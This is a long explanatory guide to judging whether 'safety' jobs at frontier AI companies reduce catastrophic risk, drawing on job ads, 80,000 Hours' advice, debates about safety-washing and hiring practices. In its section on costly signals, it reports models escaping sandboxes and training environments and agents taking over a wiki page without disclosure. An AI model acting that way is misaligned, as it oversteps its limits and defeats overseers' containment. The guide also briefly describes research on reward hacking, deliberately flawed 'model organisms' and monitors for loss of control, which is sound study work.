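# Checking whether a safety job at an AI company reduces risk

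## What "safety" means in AI companies' job titles

AI companies use the word "safety" for several different jobs. Someone with the word in their title may study how to keep control of AI systems that do not exist yet, or may take down fraudulent advertisements. Many of these jobs are at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models.

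Some applicants want a safety job because they hope to reduce catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. They need to know which harm a job would reduce, and its title is weak evidence of that. In 2026, OpenAI's careers page listed 817 openings. Thirty-two had "safety" in the title, spread over 11 departments. Eleven of these were in Trust & Safety, which deals with abuse of the company's products, and nine were in Safety Systems, which includes a research team on extreme threats. The other twelve included a robotics engineer, a data scientist and an editor in the marketing department. A search for "safety" would also miss jobs on the same list that these applicants would want to see, such as "Researcher, Alignment", "Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations" and "Data Scientist, Preparedness".

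### Six kinds of work

Safety jobs at AI companies fall roughly into alignment and interpretability research, tests for dangerous capabilities, rules and safeguards for release, trust and safety, post-training, and security. Many fit more than one category.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does. Anthropic's job ad *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes experiments "with a focus on risks from powerful future systems". A recruit might train a language model to defeat Anthropic's own safety techniques and measure how well it succeeds, or build "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Anthropic was advertising the same role in March 2026. Farquhar and Shah (2026),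 in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe a similar team that Shah leads at Google DeepMind. The team aims to reduce existential risks, and it works on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of the company does. They acknowledge that this focus on future systems has probably made the team late to useful work on present ones.

OpenAI has used the title "Alignment Science" for work with a different focus. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes work on "intent alignment", which means training models to understand what a user is asking for, act on it within safety limits, check what they did and report their limitations honestly. The team publishes research and also puts promising techniques into the models OpenAI deploys. Such honesty would matter a great deal in a system too capable for people to check, so the work may well be relevant to catastrophic risk. It also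 improves today's product, and of two people with the same title, one could work mainly on catastrophic risk and the other mainly on the product.

Other teams test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as help a user make a biological weapon. The duties of OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* include building and continuously refining evaluations of frontier models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* works in the company's Policy organization, on a team focused in 2026 on self-improving, highly autonomous AI. The engineer builds autonomous systems, sets defensive agents against them in simulated attacks, and turns the results into demonstrations for policymakers. Anthropic openly places this work "at the intersection of AI capabilities research, security, and policy". Capabilities research mainly makes models more powerful,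 and building a capable adversary to study it takes much the same skill.

The word "evaluations" is even less specific. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* job, the tests cover reasoning and helpfulness as well as safety, and they run during production training so that staff can use the scores to guide it. Someone who took that job expecting to look for dangerous capabilities would spend part of their time measuring the model's general quality.

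A company that finds a dangerous capability in its models needs a policy for responding to it and safeguards that work. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team is responsible for both, and it maintains the preparedness framework, the company's policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role involves inventing safeguards and designing red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* would build prevention, monitoring, detection and enforcement against severe cyber misuse, and balance how much the safeguards catch against speed, usefulness and user privacy. The *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety* role has the clearest link to catastrophic risk. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of their own successors, and the role covers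 any measure against loss of control, from monitors that still work on superhuman models to technical ways of verifying that parties keep to future AI safety agreements.

Trust and safety teams prevent abuse of a product and harm to its users. OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist* reviews child sexual abuse material and signs of grooming, decides on enforcement, and prepares reports for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such cases. The job involves a great deal of disturbing content and a weekend rotation. OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* is a more commercial role, on a team whose purpose is to help OpenAI "grow advertising in a way that is safe, trusted, and sustainable". The analyst designs review and escalation processes for advertisements and prepares those processes for new launches and markets. OpenAI offers $158,400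 to $220,000 for the child safety job and $189,000 to $280,000 for the advertising job.

The safety label is hardest to interpret for jobs in post-training, the training that follows a model's initial large-scale training and shapes how the model behaves and how useful it is. Anthropic's *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* works on improving the models that score another model's answers, so that training can push that model towards the answers people prefer. Anthropic counts this among the important open problems in alignment, and the job includes catching reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The company also expects "concrete improvements in both model capabilities and safety" and changes to production systems, so the same work can be both alignment research and capabilities work.

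Google DeepMind separates some of this from its team on future risks. In its *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026) posting, the team is responsible for the safety and fairness of the company's latest Gemini models. A more senior job in the same area, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, involves both kinds of work. The scientist works with the AGI Safety team and the Gemini post-training organization on training methods that go deeper than filters and refusals, for AI agents that act over long periods. Anthropic's *Research Engineer* posting for Cybersecurity RL (reinforcement learning, or training by reward) is closer to capabilities work. Anthropic wants someone to "safely advance the capabilities" of its models in defensive cybersecurity and to deliver the results into production training runs. Better defensive tools could do a lot of good, but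 even with the word "safely" in the description, the job mainly produces a more capable model.

Security staff protect the company's systems, including model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 list had several openings for infrastructure security engineers and one in insider threat detection and response. OpenAI also puts some security work under safety research. Its *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) was a May opening in the Safety Systems department. The Security department was also hiring for privacy engineering, network maintenance and audit, so "security" in a job title needs the same scrutiny as "safety".

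### Trust and safety beside catastrophic risk

Trust and safety work is real safety work. An investigator who reports a child abuser prevents a grave and certain harm, and many alignment researchers can't show that a year of their work did as much. There is also no clear line between ordinary abuse and catastrophic misuse. The department that investigates child abuse at OpenAI also advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, an expert in biological and chemical risks, and the Trust & Safety department was hiring cyber specialists for a group called Critical Harm Operations.

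Skills from trust and safety work also carry over to work on extreme harms. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Preparedness* measures how often safeguards against these harms miss something dangerous and how often they block harmless requests. People who have worked on fraud or spam will know this problem, and OpenAI lists trust and safety experience as helpful.

Applicants need to check whether a job serves their own aim. A child safety job deserves serious consideration from someone who wants to protect children online, but an applicant who wants to lower the odds of losing control of AI should probably look elsewhere, or ask whether the role leads to the company's biological and cyber work.

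### The roles that 80,000 Hours favours

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, published *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024, with smaller edits since. The review draws on three surveys of people whom its authors regard as having expertise, and its recommendation is "it's complicated".

80,000 Hours favours four types of role:

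- technical safety research and engineering, including alignment, interpretability and threat modelling (working out how a system could cause harm)
- some AI governance research and advocacy
- the design of company policies and processes for releasing systems safely
- information security, such as protecting model weights from theft

80,000 Hours' list of favoured roles does not include general post-training or trust and safety. Its reasoning is that each role on the list addresses a particular source of danger, such as the lack of alignment methods that will work on much more powerful systems, so a person in that role can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Security is perhaps the clearest example, as 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems helps however responsible the company is, whereas the value of a communications job depends heavily on the employer.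 It is warier of governance roles because staff in them help shape the rules for their own employer and its competitors.

80,000 Hours thinks most other jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI. The companies are trying to build highly powerful general AI, and competition gives them reason to hurry. Researchers who scale up models contribute directly. People in sales, fundraising, recruitment or operations contribute by making the company more successful, which leaves everyone less time to deal with the risks. 80,000 Hours advises avoiding such roles unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leadership and structures. It allows for exceptions, such as an operations job that helps a safety team coordinate with the rest of the organisation.

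The favoured roles can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and arguably accelerated the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but concedes that it is very controversial which research does.

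The review is dated in treating post-training as less likely than larger models or better data to bring powerful AI closer. Anthropic now credits the reinforcement learning team behind the cybersecurity job with a significant effect on its models' autonomy, coding and reasoning. Post-training of that sort looks like full capabilities work, so the older distinction should give an applicant little reassurance.

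80,000 Hours is also an interested party. It discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and that Amodei owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Critics have also disputed its decision to list vacancies at these companies on its job board.

### Safety-washing

Environmentalists call it greenwashing when a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. A standard example is a hotel asking guests to reuse their towels, which saves some water and also cuts the laundry bill. In July 2022, Adam Scholl proposed "safetywashing" as the AI equivalent. Scholl expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to present their projects as better for alignment than they were. The word was probably already in use, since one commenter recalled hearing it often while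 working on AI ethics in 2018.

People now use the term for two worries. One is that the work itself is mislabelled. Scholl gave the example of a start-up that was training models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project harmed safety more than it helped. A job can be mislabelled in the same way, when its title includes "safety" or "alignment" but its duties are to make a product more capable.

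The other worry is that the safety work is real but the company uses it as publicity. Scholl opened with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. According to an account that Scholl relied on but did not fully trust, Chevron spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. An AI company could likewise hire excellent safety researchers and feature them in interviews, but give them little power over what it builds or releases. Some critics go further and argue that safety staff lend a company legitimacy regardless of what they achieve.

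An applicant can learn a fair amount about whether a safety title fits the work by reading the listed duties. Judging whether the company acts on its safety work takes other evidence, such as whether a safety team's findings have ever delayed a release, and job descriptions rarely include that. Either problem can occur without the other. A reward-modelling researcher may have a misleading title at a company that takes safety seriously, while an alignment researcher may do work that fits the title at a company that ignores the results.

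Accusations of "safety-washing" are hard to prove. Outsiders can measure a power company's carbon emissions, but people who work on AI safety disagree about what counts as progress, and the term can be used to attack anyone with a different approach. A researcher who finds the arguments that AI could cause human extinction weak, and who works on AI errors in medical diagnosis, is making AI safer in an ordinary sense of the word. Calling that a safety job is not deceptive, but the job is a poor fit for someone who wants to work on catastrophic risk.

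The "safety" label could also spread without any change in the work. A company under pressure to form its first safety team could hire specialists or give existing staff a new title, and its next job advertisement might read much the same either way.

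## Checking a role from public evidence

An applicant can check a good deal about a safety job before applying. It makes sense to begin with the advertisement, which is quick to read, and finish with the company's conduct, which is harder to fake:

1. Read the duties with the word "safety" removed.
2. Read the team's stated purpose and find out whom it reports to.
3. Compare both with what the team published or changed in the past year.
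4. Compare the resources the company promised with what it delivered.
5. Look for costly signals, which are actions that would be expensive for the company unless it meant what it said.

A public argument about one OpenAI job shows how much the first few checks can establish. In the July forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that the careers organisation should stop sending people to a company that had broken its promises about safety. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied that the board had already limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Raemon then asked how Barnes could tell a real safety job from a fake one, using OpenAI's opening for an Alignment Science researcher as the test case.

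### The duties without the label

That job looked like ordinary machine learning work if you ignored the word "alignment". The recruit would write fast code for training models, run experiments to find which changes were real improvements, and build tools for collecting data from human workers. OpenAI wanted someone who was keen to push the limits of what language models could do and who also wanted powerful AI to stay under human control. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that the job was a capabilities role, with alignment in name only.

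That is only a little better than chance, and the listed duties could hardly have supported a stronger conclusion. Even an engineer who studies how models deceive their overseers writes training code and collects human data, so an applicant can learn very little from such generic duties about whether a role reduces risk.

The specific duties in a job posting are more informative than the word "safety". Without that word, OpenAI's job on recursive self-improvement would still involve building monitors that work on superhuman models, which is plainly about loss of control, and the analyst job in advertising would still be about reviewing advertisements. A company also has a practical reason to describe specific duties accurately, since it needs applicants who can do them. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) use much the same reasoning in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their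 plans?* to infer company strategy from hiring pages. For example, an advertisement for a camera software engineer suggests a device with a camera.

### The team's purpose and who can overrule it

Barnes thought the duties were fine once it was clear which team they belonged to. OpenAI said its Alignment Science team worked on making AI systems follow human intent even when people could no longer supervise them directly. Barnes was excited for people to work there, and also favoured the Preparedness team. Barnes was more cautious about Safety Systems because there was a greater risk of safety work blending into product work, but thought some of the team's listed problems, such as detecting unknown kinds of harm, were clearly worth working on.

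Barnes wouldn't give a probability, but said all this depended on OpenAI's team descriptions not being straightforward lies. The job board left out other safety-sounding jobs at OpenAI because Barnes wasn't confident they were about safety.

Raemon answered that OpenAI's descriptions of itself were weak evidence because the company had already broken a clear written promise to a safety team. A description could also mislead without containing a lie. A team that improves today's models and calls this alignment may be learning things that will help with far more capable systems, may sincerely but wrongly believe that it is, or may use the word mainly because it sounds good. Raemon thought outsiders would struggle to tell which was the case, and that anyone recommending the job had a duty to form their own view.

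Raemon has the stronger argument in this exchange. The team description comes from the same company as the job advertisement, so it does little to confirm the advertisement's claims, and an applicant should treat it as another claim to check. Barnes was still right to look at the team, because a team's purpose is a better guide to next year's work than a list of programming tasks.

The reporting line matters because a team can do excellent work that nobody has to act on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes part of this line for catastrophic risks. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Someone who joins the Preparedness team therefore has a formal route to the people who decide on releases, but the team has no veto.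 If an applicant can't find an equivalent route for another team, the interview is a good place to ask about it.

### What the team has done since

Barnes said it would count against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal changed to focus less on safety. Outsiders can check both signs, and more than two years have passed since Barnes proposed them.

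The evidence on Alignment Science is mixed. OpenAI was still advertising for it in 2026 and mentions published research in the advertisement. This is again the company's own account, so an applicant should look for recent papers and check whether their authors work on the team. The stated goal looks weaker than it did. In 2024 OpenAI emphasized systems too capable for people to supervise, whereas the 2026 job centres on intent alignment. One job may be narrower than its team, and OpenAI now has separate openings in alignment and in recursive self-improvement, so some of the longer-term work may be done elsewhere. Even so, by Barnes's test, this job needs a closer look than it did in 2024.

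The Preparedness team comes out better, though mostly on evidence that Barnes's signs don't cover. For a team that tests models and sets safeguards, a changed decision is better evidence than a paper. The team was still hiring in 2026, and that summer its framework affected what OpenAI did. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. At that threshold, the framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI cited this finding as one reason for tightening controls on training.

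The stated goal could still change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An applicant can compare the new version with the old one to see whether any threshold has moved or any requirement has become optional.

Safety Systems is a whole department and too broad for either sign. It has some standing in the company. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists its head among the leaders who can propose changes to the policy OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law. These facts are little help in judging a particular job there. Barnes took the same view in 2024 and judged roles in Safety Systems by the problem they addressed.

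Barnes's publication test also has to fit the team's work. A year without papers is a bad sign for an alignment research team, but it means little for people who guard model weights, who may have good reasons to publish nothing. Company news can't replace looking up the team. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *Safety* news page covered a tool for stopping AI workloads and new protections for teenagers. Both are safety work, but different people probably worked on them.

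### Promised and delivered resources

Raemon was referring to OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its compute, the processing power used for AI research. Several senior members resigned in spring 2024, citing a lack of support. 80,000 Hours recounts that they had reportedly not received access to that compute, and that OpenAI then dissolved the team. Raemon adds that the promise covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had at the time, which would have been a much smaller share of what it had later.

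This case is the most useful one for someone weighing a single research job, because the team would have passed the earlier checks. Its work bore directly on catastrophic risk, and its staff cared enough about that work to resign. A recruit could have had an accurate job title and an excellent manager but still been unable to run the experiments. Rebecca, another commenter in the thread, pointed out that such a person would even struggle to build research skills for a later job, and would learn office politics instead.

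The lesson applies most strongly to work that needs a lot of compute. A security engineer or a child safety investigator depends on other things, such as the authority to block a launch or enough colleagues to handle the cases. Whatever the resource, an applicant should find out how much the company promised, over what period, and whether anyone on the team has confirmed receiving it. Silence from former staff doesn't confirm that the company kept its promise, because they may have agreed not to criticise it. OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign such agreements until 2024.

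It also helps to separate a broken promise from a changed policy. Raemon first listed OpenAI's decision to drop its restrictions on military use as further evidence of bad faith. Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, objected that OpenAI had never promised to keep those restrictions, and that calling the change a betrayal made it harder to hold the company to the promises it did make. Raemon found this plausible and edited the comment. Disliking a policy change may be a good reason to turn down the job, but the change doesn't show that the company will withhold resources from its safety staff.

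### Costly signals and the 2026 pauses

80,000 Hours advises giving more weight to large expenditures, corporate deals and other costly investments than to company statements. In 2024, Raemon applied a similar standard to OpenAI, looking for actions that would be very unlikely if the company were only using safety to attract recruits and keep regulators away. A new safety team wouldn't have reassured Raemon, since OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good.

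OpenAI has since done something closer to that. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused AI training for two weeks. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives this incident and the Astra finding as the company's reasons for strengthening its safeguards. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused again on September 20, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. This second pause covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted until October 1.

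A company in a race loses ground on days without frontier training, and the new controls also use compute. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring adds 20% compute overhead during development. The 20% promised to Superalignment was for research on future systems, whereas this monitoring guards the models OpenAI is training now, so it doesn't fulfill that promise. A company could devote a lot of compute to monitoring and still leave its alignment researchers with too little.

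OpenAI also had reasons to pause that have little to do with long-term risk. A model that breaks into another company's systems is a legal and commercial problem for whoever trained it. The pauses were also temporary, and Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause. If so, the lack of a pause doesn't count against Anthropic, but outsiders can't easily check the claim.

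The public record of incidents is also incomplete, so a count of pauses and incident reports includes only those that became public. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it.

On balance, the pauses are real evidence that OpenAI will give up some speed to keep its models contained. They should raise an applicant's opinion of jobs in containment, monitoring, security and preparedness, because the company has now stopped training over the problems those jobs address. They are much weaker evidence about jobs in long-term alignment research. The best evidence about those jobs is in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, which reports that many workloads stayed paused in August until OpenAI could move them to more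 secure environments, and that the company gave priority to moving its safety and alignment work. The pauses provide almost no evidence about jobs in reward modelling or trust and safety.

OpenAI has also changed its rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards from training to release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model has to pass a review before staff can use it and again before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as aviation's would be hard.

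A rule like this is easy to announce, as the promise to Superalignment was. It becomes stronger evidence of OpenAI's commitment if a review delays a model the company wants to release, or sends it back for more work. For a single job, the reviews matter if the person's results are used in them. A researcher who tests whether a monitor can catch a misbehaving model may directly affect whether that model moves forward, while someone who improves the model's answers probably won't, even with "alignment" in their title.

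### Job board listings and company ratings

A listing on the 80,000 Hours job board can save an applicant some searching, but it shouldn't replace these checks. 80,000 Hours says a listing endorses the role, not the organisation. Its staff normally spend less than a minute on the details of a posting when they know the organisation and the type of role. They take longer over unfamiliar ones and sometimes consult experts. 80,000 Hours asks readers to treat a listing as a mildly good sign and to infer nothing from its absence, which seems about right given how brief the reviews can be. 80,000 Hours also uses language models to help summarise job descriptions, so anyone checking the duties should read the company's own page.

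80,000 Hours has tightened its job board's policy on frontier AI companies. In February 2024, its main reason for listing non-safety roles at these companies was that one could be the best career step for some readers. Conor Barnes has since written, in a comment collected in *All of Conor Barnes 🔶's Comments + Replies*, that the board does not post capabilities roles at these companies and tries to leave out jobs that are only safety-washing. Barnes added that the board makes mistakes and welcomes reports of jobs that are safety in name only. It also won't list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than someone else.

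The dispute also changed the wording beside OpenAI's jobs. By August 2024, the board had replaced "recommended" with "posted" and "considerations" with "concerns about doing harm". Raemon called this an improvement, but some commenters doubted that any disclaimer would do much, because people would still see a listing as approval of the company. That problem may grow as the board concentrates on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

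A job advertisement can change after someone has vetted it. In 2023 a critic called Remmelt complained about several jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board, including one for a software engineer on OpenAI's human data team. 80,000 Hours took that job down because the posting by then looked more focused on capabilities than the version it had first received. An applicant should save a copy of the advertisement on the day they apply and read it again before accepting an offer.

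Ratings of whole companies are even less direct evidence about a single job. 80,000 Hours recommends AI Lab Watch, a website that scores frontier AI companies on matters such as how well they can assess the dangers of their models and how they govern themselves. In the August 2024 ranking that 80,000 Hours reports, Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and Microsoft far behind. That ranking came two years before OpenAI's pauses and is too old to settle a choice between employers now. Before using any such score, an applicant should check the date of the last assessment and whether it covers the events of 2026.

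A current rating of the company is most useful for jobs such as communications, where the employer matters most. A capabilities job, such as Anthropic's in cybersecurity, isn't a safety job even if the company scores high.

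## Questions for the employer and checks after joining

Applicants can't learn from job advertisements or company news how a team spent last month, so the interview is their best chance to find out. 80,000 Hours expects most staff to be honest, but warns that they work at the company partly because they support its decisions, so taking their word for everything gives a biased picture. Good questions are ones that an honest supporter of the company might have to answer with bad news, and whose answers someone else could confirm.

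| Question | Informative answer | Evasive answer | Who else could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm does this work reduce, and how? | One harm, the steps by which the work reduces it, and a weakness in the argument | "Everything we do here is about safety" | An outside researcher who studies the same harm |
| How did the team spend the last three months? | A rough split of time, including work for launches | The team's mission again | Someone who joined the team recently |
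| How much compute and how many staff does the team have? | Amounts, and a request that the company refused | "We get what we need" | A former member of the team |
| Which decision did the team change, and who could have overruled it? | A release that the company delayed or altered, and the executive who approved the change | "Leadership really values our input" | Staff who run or release the models |
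| Can the company move me to other work? | How many people moved last year, for how long, and who decided | "We're all pretty flexible" | Someone who moved |
| What can I publish or say, now and after I leave? | The written policy, with the exit and equity terms | "It's never come up" | An employment lawyer who reads the documents |

The sample answers are invented. The question about harm is adapted from a questionnaire for research papers, and the one about decisions is based on a Google DeepMind team leader's account of how safety techniques reach products. The last two questions are based on 80,000 Hours' warnings about changes of role and pressure on former staff. The other two are inferences from problems already described, namely that job advertisements include little detail about daily work and that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got the compute it was promised.

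### How the work reduces harm

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, that researchers can use to examine whether a paper reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Eight of the sheet's 15 questions are about the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, six are about whether it improves safety more than general capabilities, and the last leaves room for doubts. Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer is decisive.

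Several of the questions work for a job with hardly any change:

- Which hazards or failures does the work directly affect?
- In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden loss of life on a large scale?
- How does it improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it speed up capabilities or bring the dangers closer?
- Does it make models much less capable or less profitable?

Applicants can ask whether a safeguard makes the product worse, because a company under competitive pressure may drop one that does. Applicants for policy or operations jobs can also ask about indirect effects, such as those on audits, incident reports and the resources of safety teams, which Hendrycks and Mazeika count among the things that affect risk. Other questions, such as how sensitive a result is to training settings, apply only to papers.

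Hendrycks and Mazeika also filled in a sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it. They argued that the method could make it harder for a future AI to exploit flaws in the goal it was given. They also wrote that the method makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs and more expensive to train, and that related research had improved the general performance of language models. A manager who can be this frank about their own team's work has probably thought seriously about it.

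However, one critic in an online discussion of safety-washing compared the sheets to the safety questionnaires that psychology students complete before running a study. The critic said most students did what they had planned anyway and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The critic also thought almost any AI paper could help with existential risk in some far-fetched scenario, and worried that the sheets would push researchers with nothing to say about safety to claim a benefit.

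Someone who worked for Hendrycks replied that researchers already make such claims in conversation and in blog posts, where they can change them to suit the audience. A written answer to a fixed question gives critics something specific to challenge. Someone who wrote a capabilities paper would have to admit that it was one or defend a strained argument in public. They accepted that none of this would help if reviewers only checked that the boxes were ticked.

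The critic's worry applies more strongly to interviews, where answers aren't published and the interviewer can tailor them to the applicant. It helps to ask two people the same question separately. If the manager describes the job as monitoring deceptive models and a future colleague describes it as making the chatbot refuse less often, the colleague's description is probably more accurate.

### Time, compute and staff

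A believable account of the team's last three months will include some unglamorous work, such as three weeks spent fixing a filter before a launch. If the manager keeps talking about the team's purpose, the applicant can ask what its newest member did last week.

A recent hire is a good person to contact. Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of AI models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he advised people seeking help from a team to write to someone who had joined in the last six months, because junior staff have more time to reply than the leader does.

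An applicant can ask which requests for compute the company has refused. Most research teams want more compute than they have, so a manager who can describe a rejected request and the reason for it probably knows how the company allocates compute. "We get what we need" is a weak answer from an alignment team that trains large models. The applicant can also ask how many people left in the past year and whether the company replaced them. Support staff also matter. Nanda said DeepMind's AGI safety team had recently set up a small engineering group to speed up everyone else's research, and thought it had made a big difference.

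### Effects on models and decisions

A team can have plenty of compute and still change nothing about the models people use. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that getting a technique into a production model is much harder than getting a safety team to work on it. The people who decide what goes into these models care about four things:

- effectiveness: whether the technique solves a problem they care about
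- side effects: whether it damages performance, for example by blocking harmless requests
- running cost: extra training data adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, while checking every query with a second large model is expensive
- implementation cost: how much existing code engineers have to change, and how many other teams have to agree

Nanda illustrated the last of these by imagining finding the concept of being ethical inside Google's Gemini model and strengthening it. This would take very little computation, but engineers would have to alter complex, highly optimised code that many other teams rely on, and those teams might well resist. A separate classifier that only reads the model's output would be easier to add.

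An applicant can ask about the last technique the team tried to get into a released model, and how it did on each of the four conditions. A convincing answer might be that a monitor for cyberattacks caught most of the test cases but also flagged ordinary programming questions, so the product team rejected it until the researchers had halved the false alarms. Engineers who run the models could confirm this, and the company may have described the safeguard in the model's system card, the safety document published with a release. An answer like "Our research informs all our models" gives the applicant nothing to check. If the team tests models or writes policy, the applicant can instead ask which decision would have gone the other way without it.

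New recruits shouldn't expect to win these arguments themselves. Nanda said that a few senior people at DeepMind deal with the rest of the company, and that most safety staff help by giving them good evidence and working code. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that Beth Barnes, who leads the AI evaluation organisation METR, was more pessimistic. She thought many technical people joined these companies hoping to influence management, then spent their time on research and lacked the skills for internal politics. Nanda saw some truth in this. A junior researcher should therefore find out how much influence the team's leaders have.

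A senior person's assurance can fail if someone else makes the decision. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes a campaign inside the company against a Pentagon contract with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. By Turner's account, senior management insisted that Google wouldn't sign such a contract. Turner sent a 25-page counterproposal to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff, but Google signed anyway. Turner admits that readers can't verify his account of private conversations, and the dispute was about military use rather than safety research. Still, a candidate who gets a promise in an interview should ask who could reverse it.

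### Changes to the job

80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for jobs aimed at catastrophic risk to try out for other roles. An applicant who agrees should ask the new team all six questions, because the answers about the original team no longer apply.

Existing staff may also have little power to refuse a project. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind's London office will soon vote on a union that would represent 1,200 employees. The organisers want an agreement that lets staff refuse some work on ethical grounds, especially technology for automated killing. This suggests that staff don't already have a secure right to refuse.

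Most employers will want some freedom to reassign people, so a promise of no changes is unrealistic. A manager could more credibly explain that two researchers helped with the spring launch for six weeks and then returned to their projects. The applicant can ask to speak to one of those researchers, and can email the manager the expected split of work so that both sides have a record. The email may not bind the company, but it makes a later change easier to raise.

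### Limits on speaking and leaving

Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' equity to stop them from criticising the company. The exit agreement banned criticism for life and prohibited employees from even acknowledging that it existed, according to Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen it and is quoted in Futurism. Anyone who broke the agreement or refused to sign it could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

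*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. After press coverage, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity or enforce the ban on criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he hadn't known about the equity threat. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents suggested he had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat "egregious and unusual".

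These agreements made former employees much less useful to applicants, because those who had signed one would not have admitted it even if asked directly.

Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has dropped and no longer enforces, according to Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, drawing on Washington Post reporting, describes Google DeepMind contracts that ban criticism of the company even after people leave. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) also covers the staff's campaign against these terms. Google says it doesn't plan to enforce the ban against former employees and has started removing it from new contracts, but it hasn't changed the old ones. One employee suspected that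 an unenforceable clause was there to intimidate people.

An applicant should ask for the employment contract, the equity plan and any standard exit agreement before accepting. A lawyer can check whether a ban on criticizing the company continues after an employee leaves, whether keeping the equity depends on signing something later, and whether staff can talk about the terms. If the company won't share the exit agreement, that is a bad sign.

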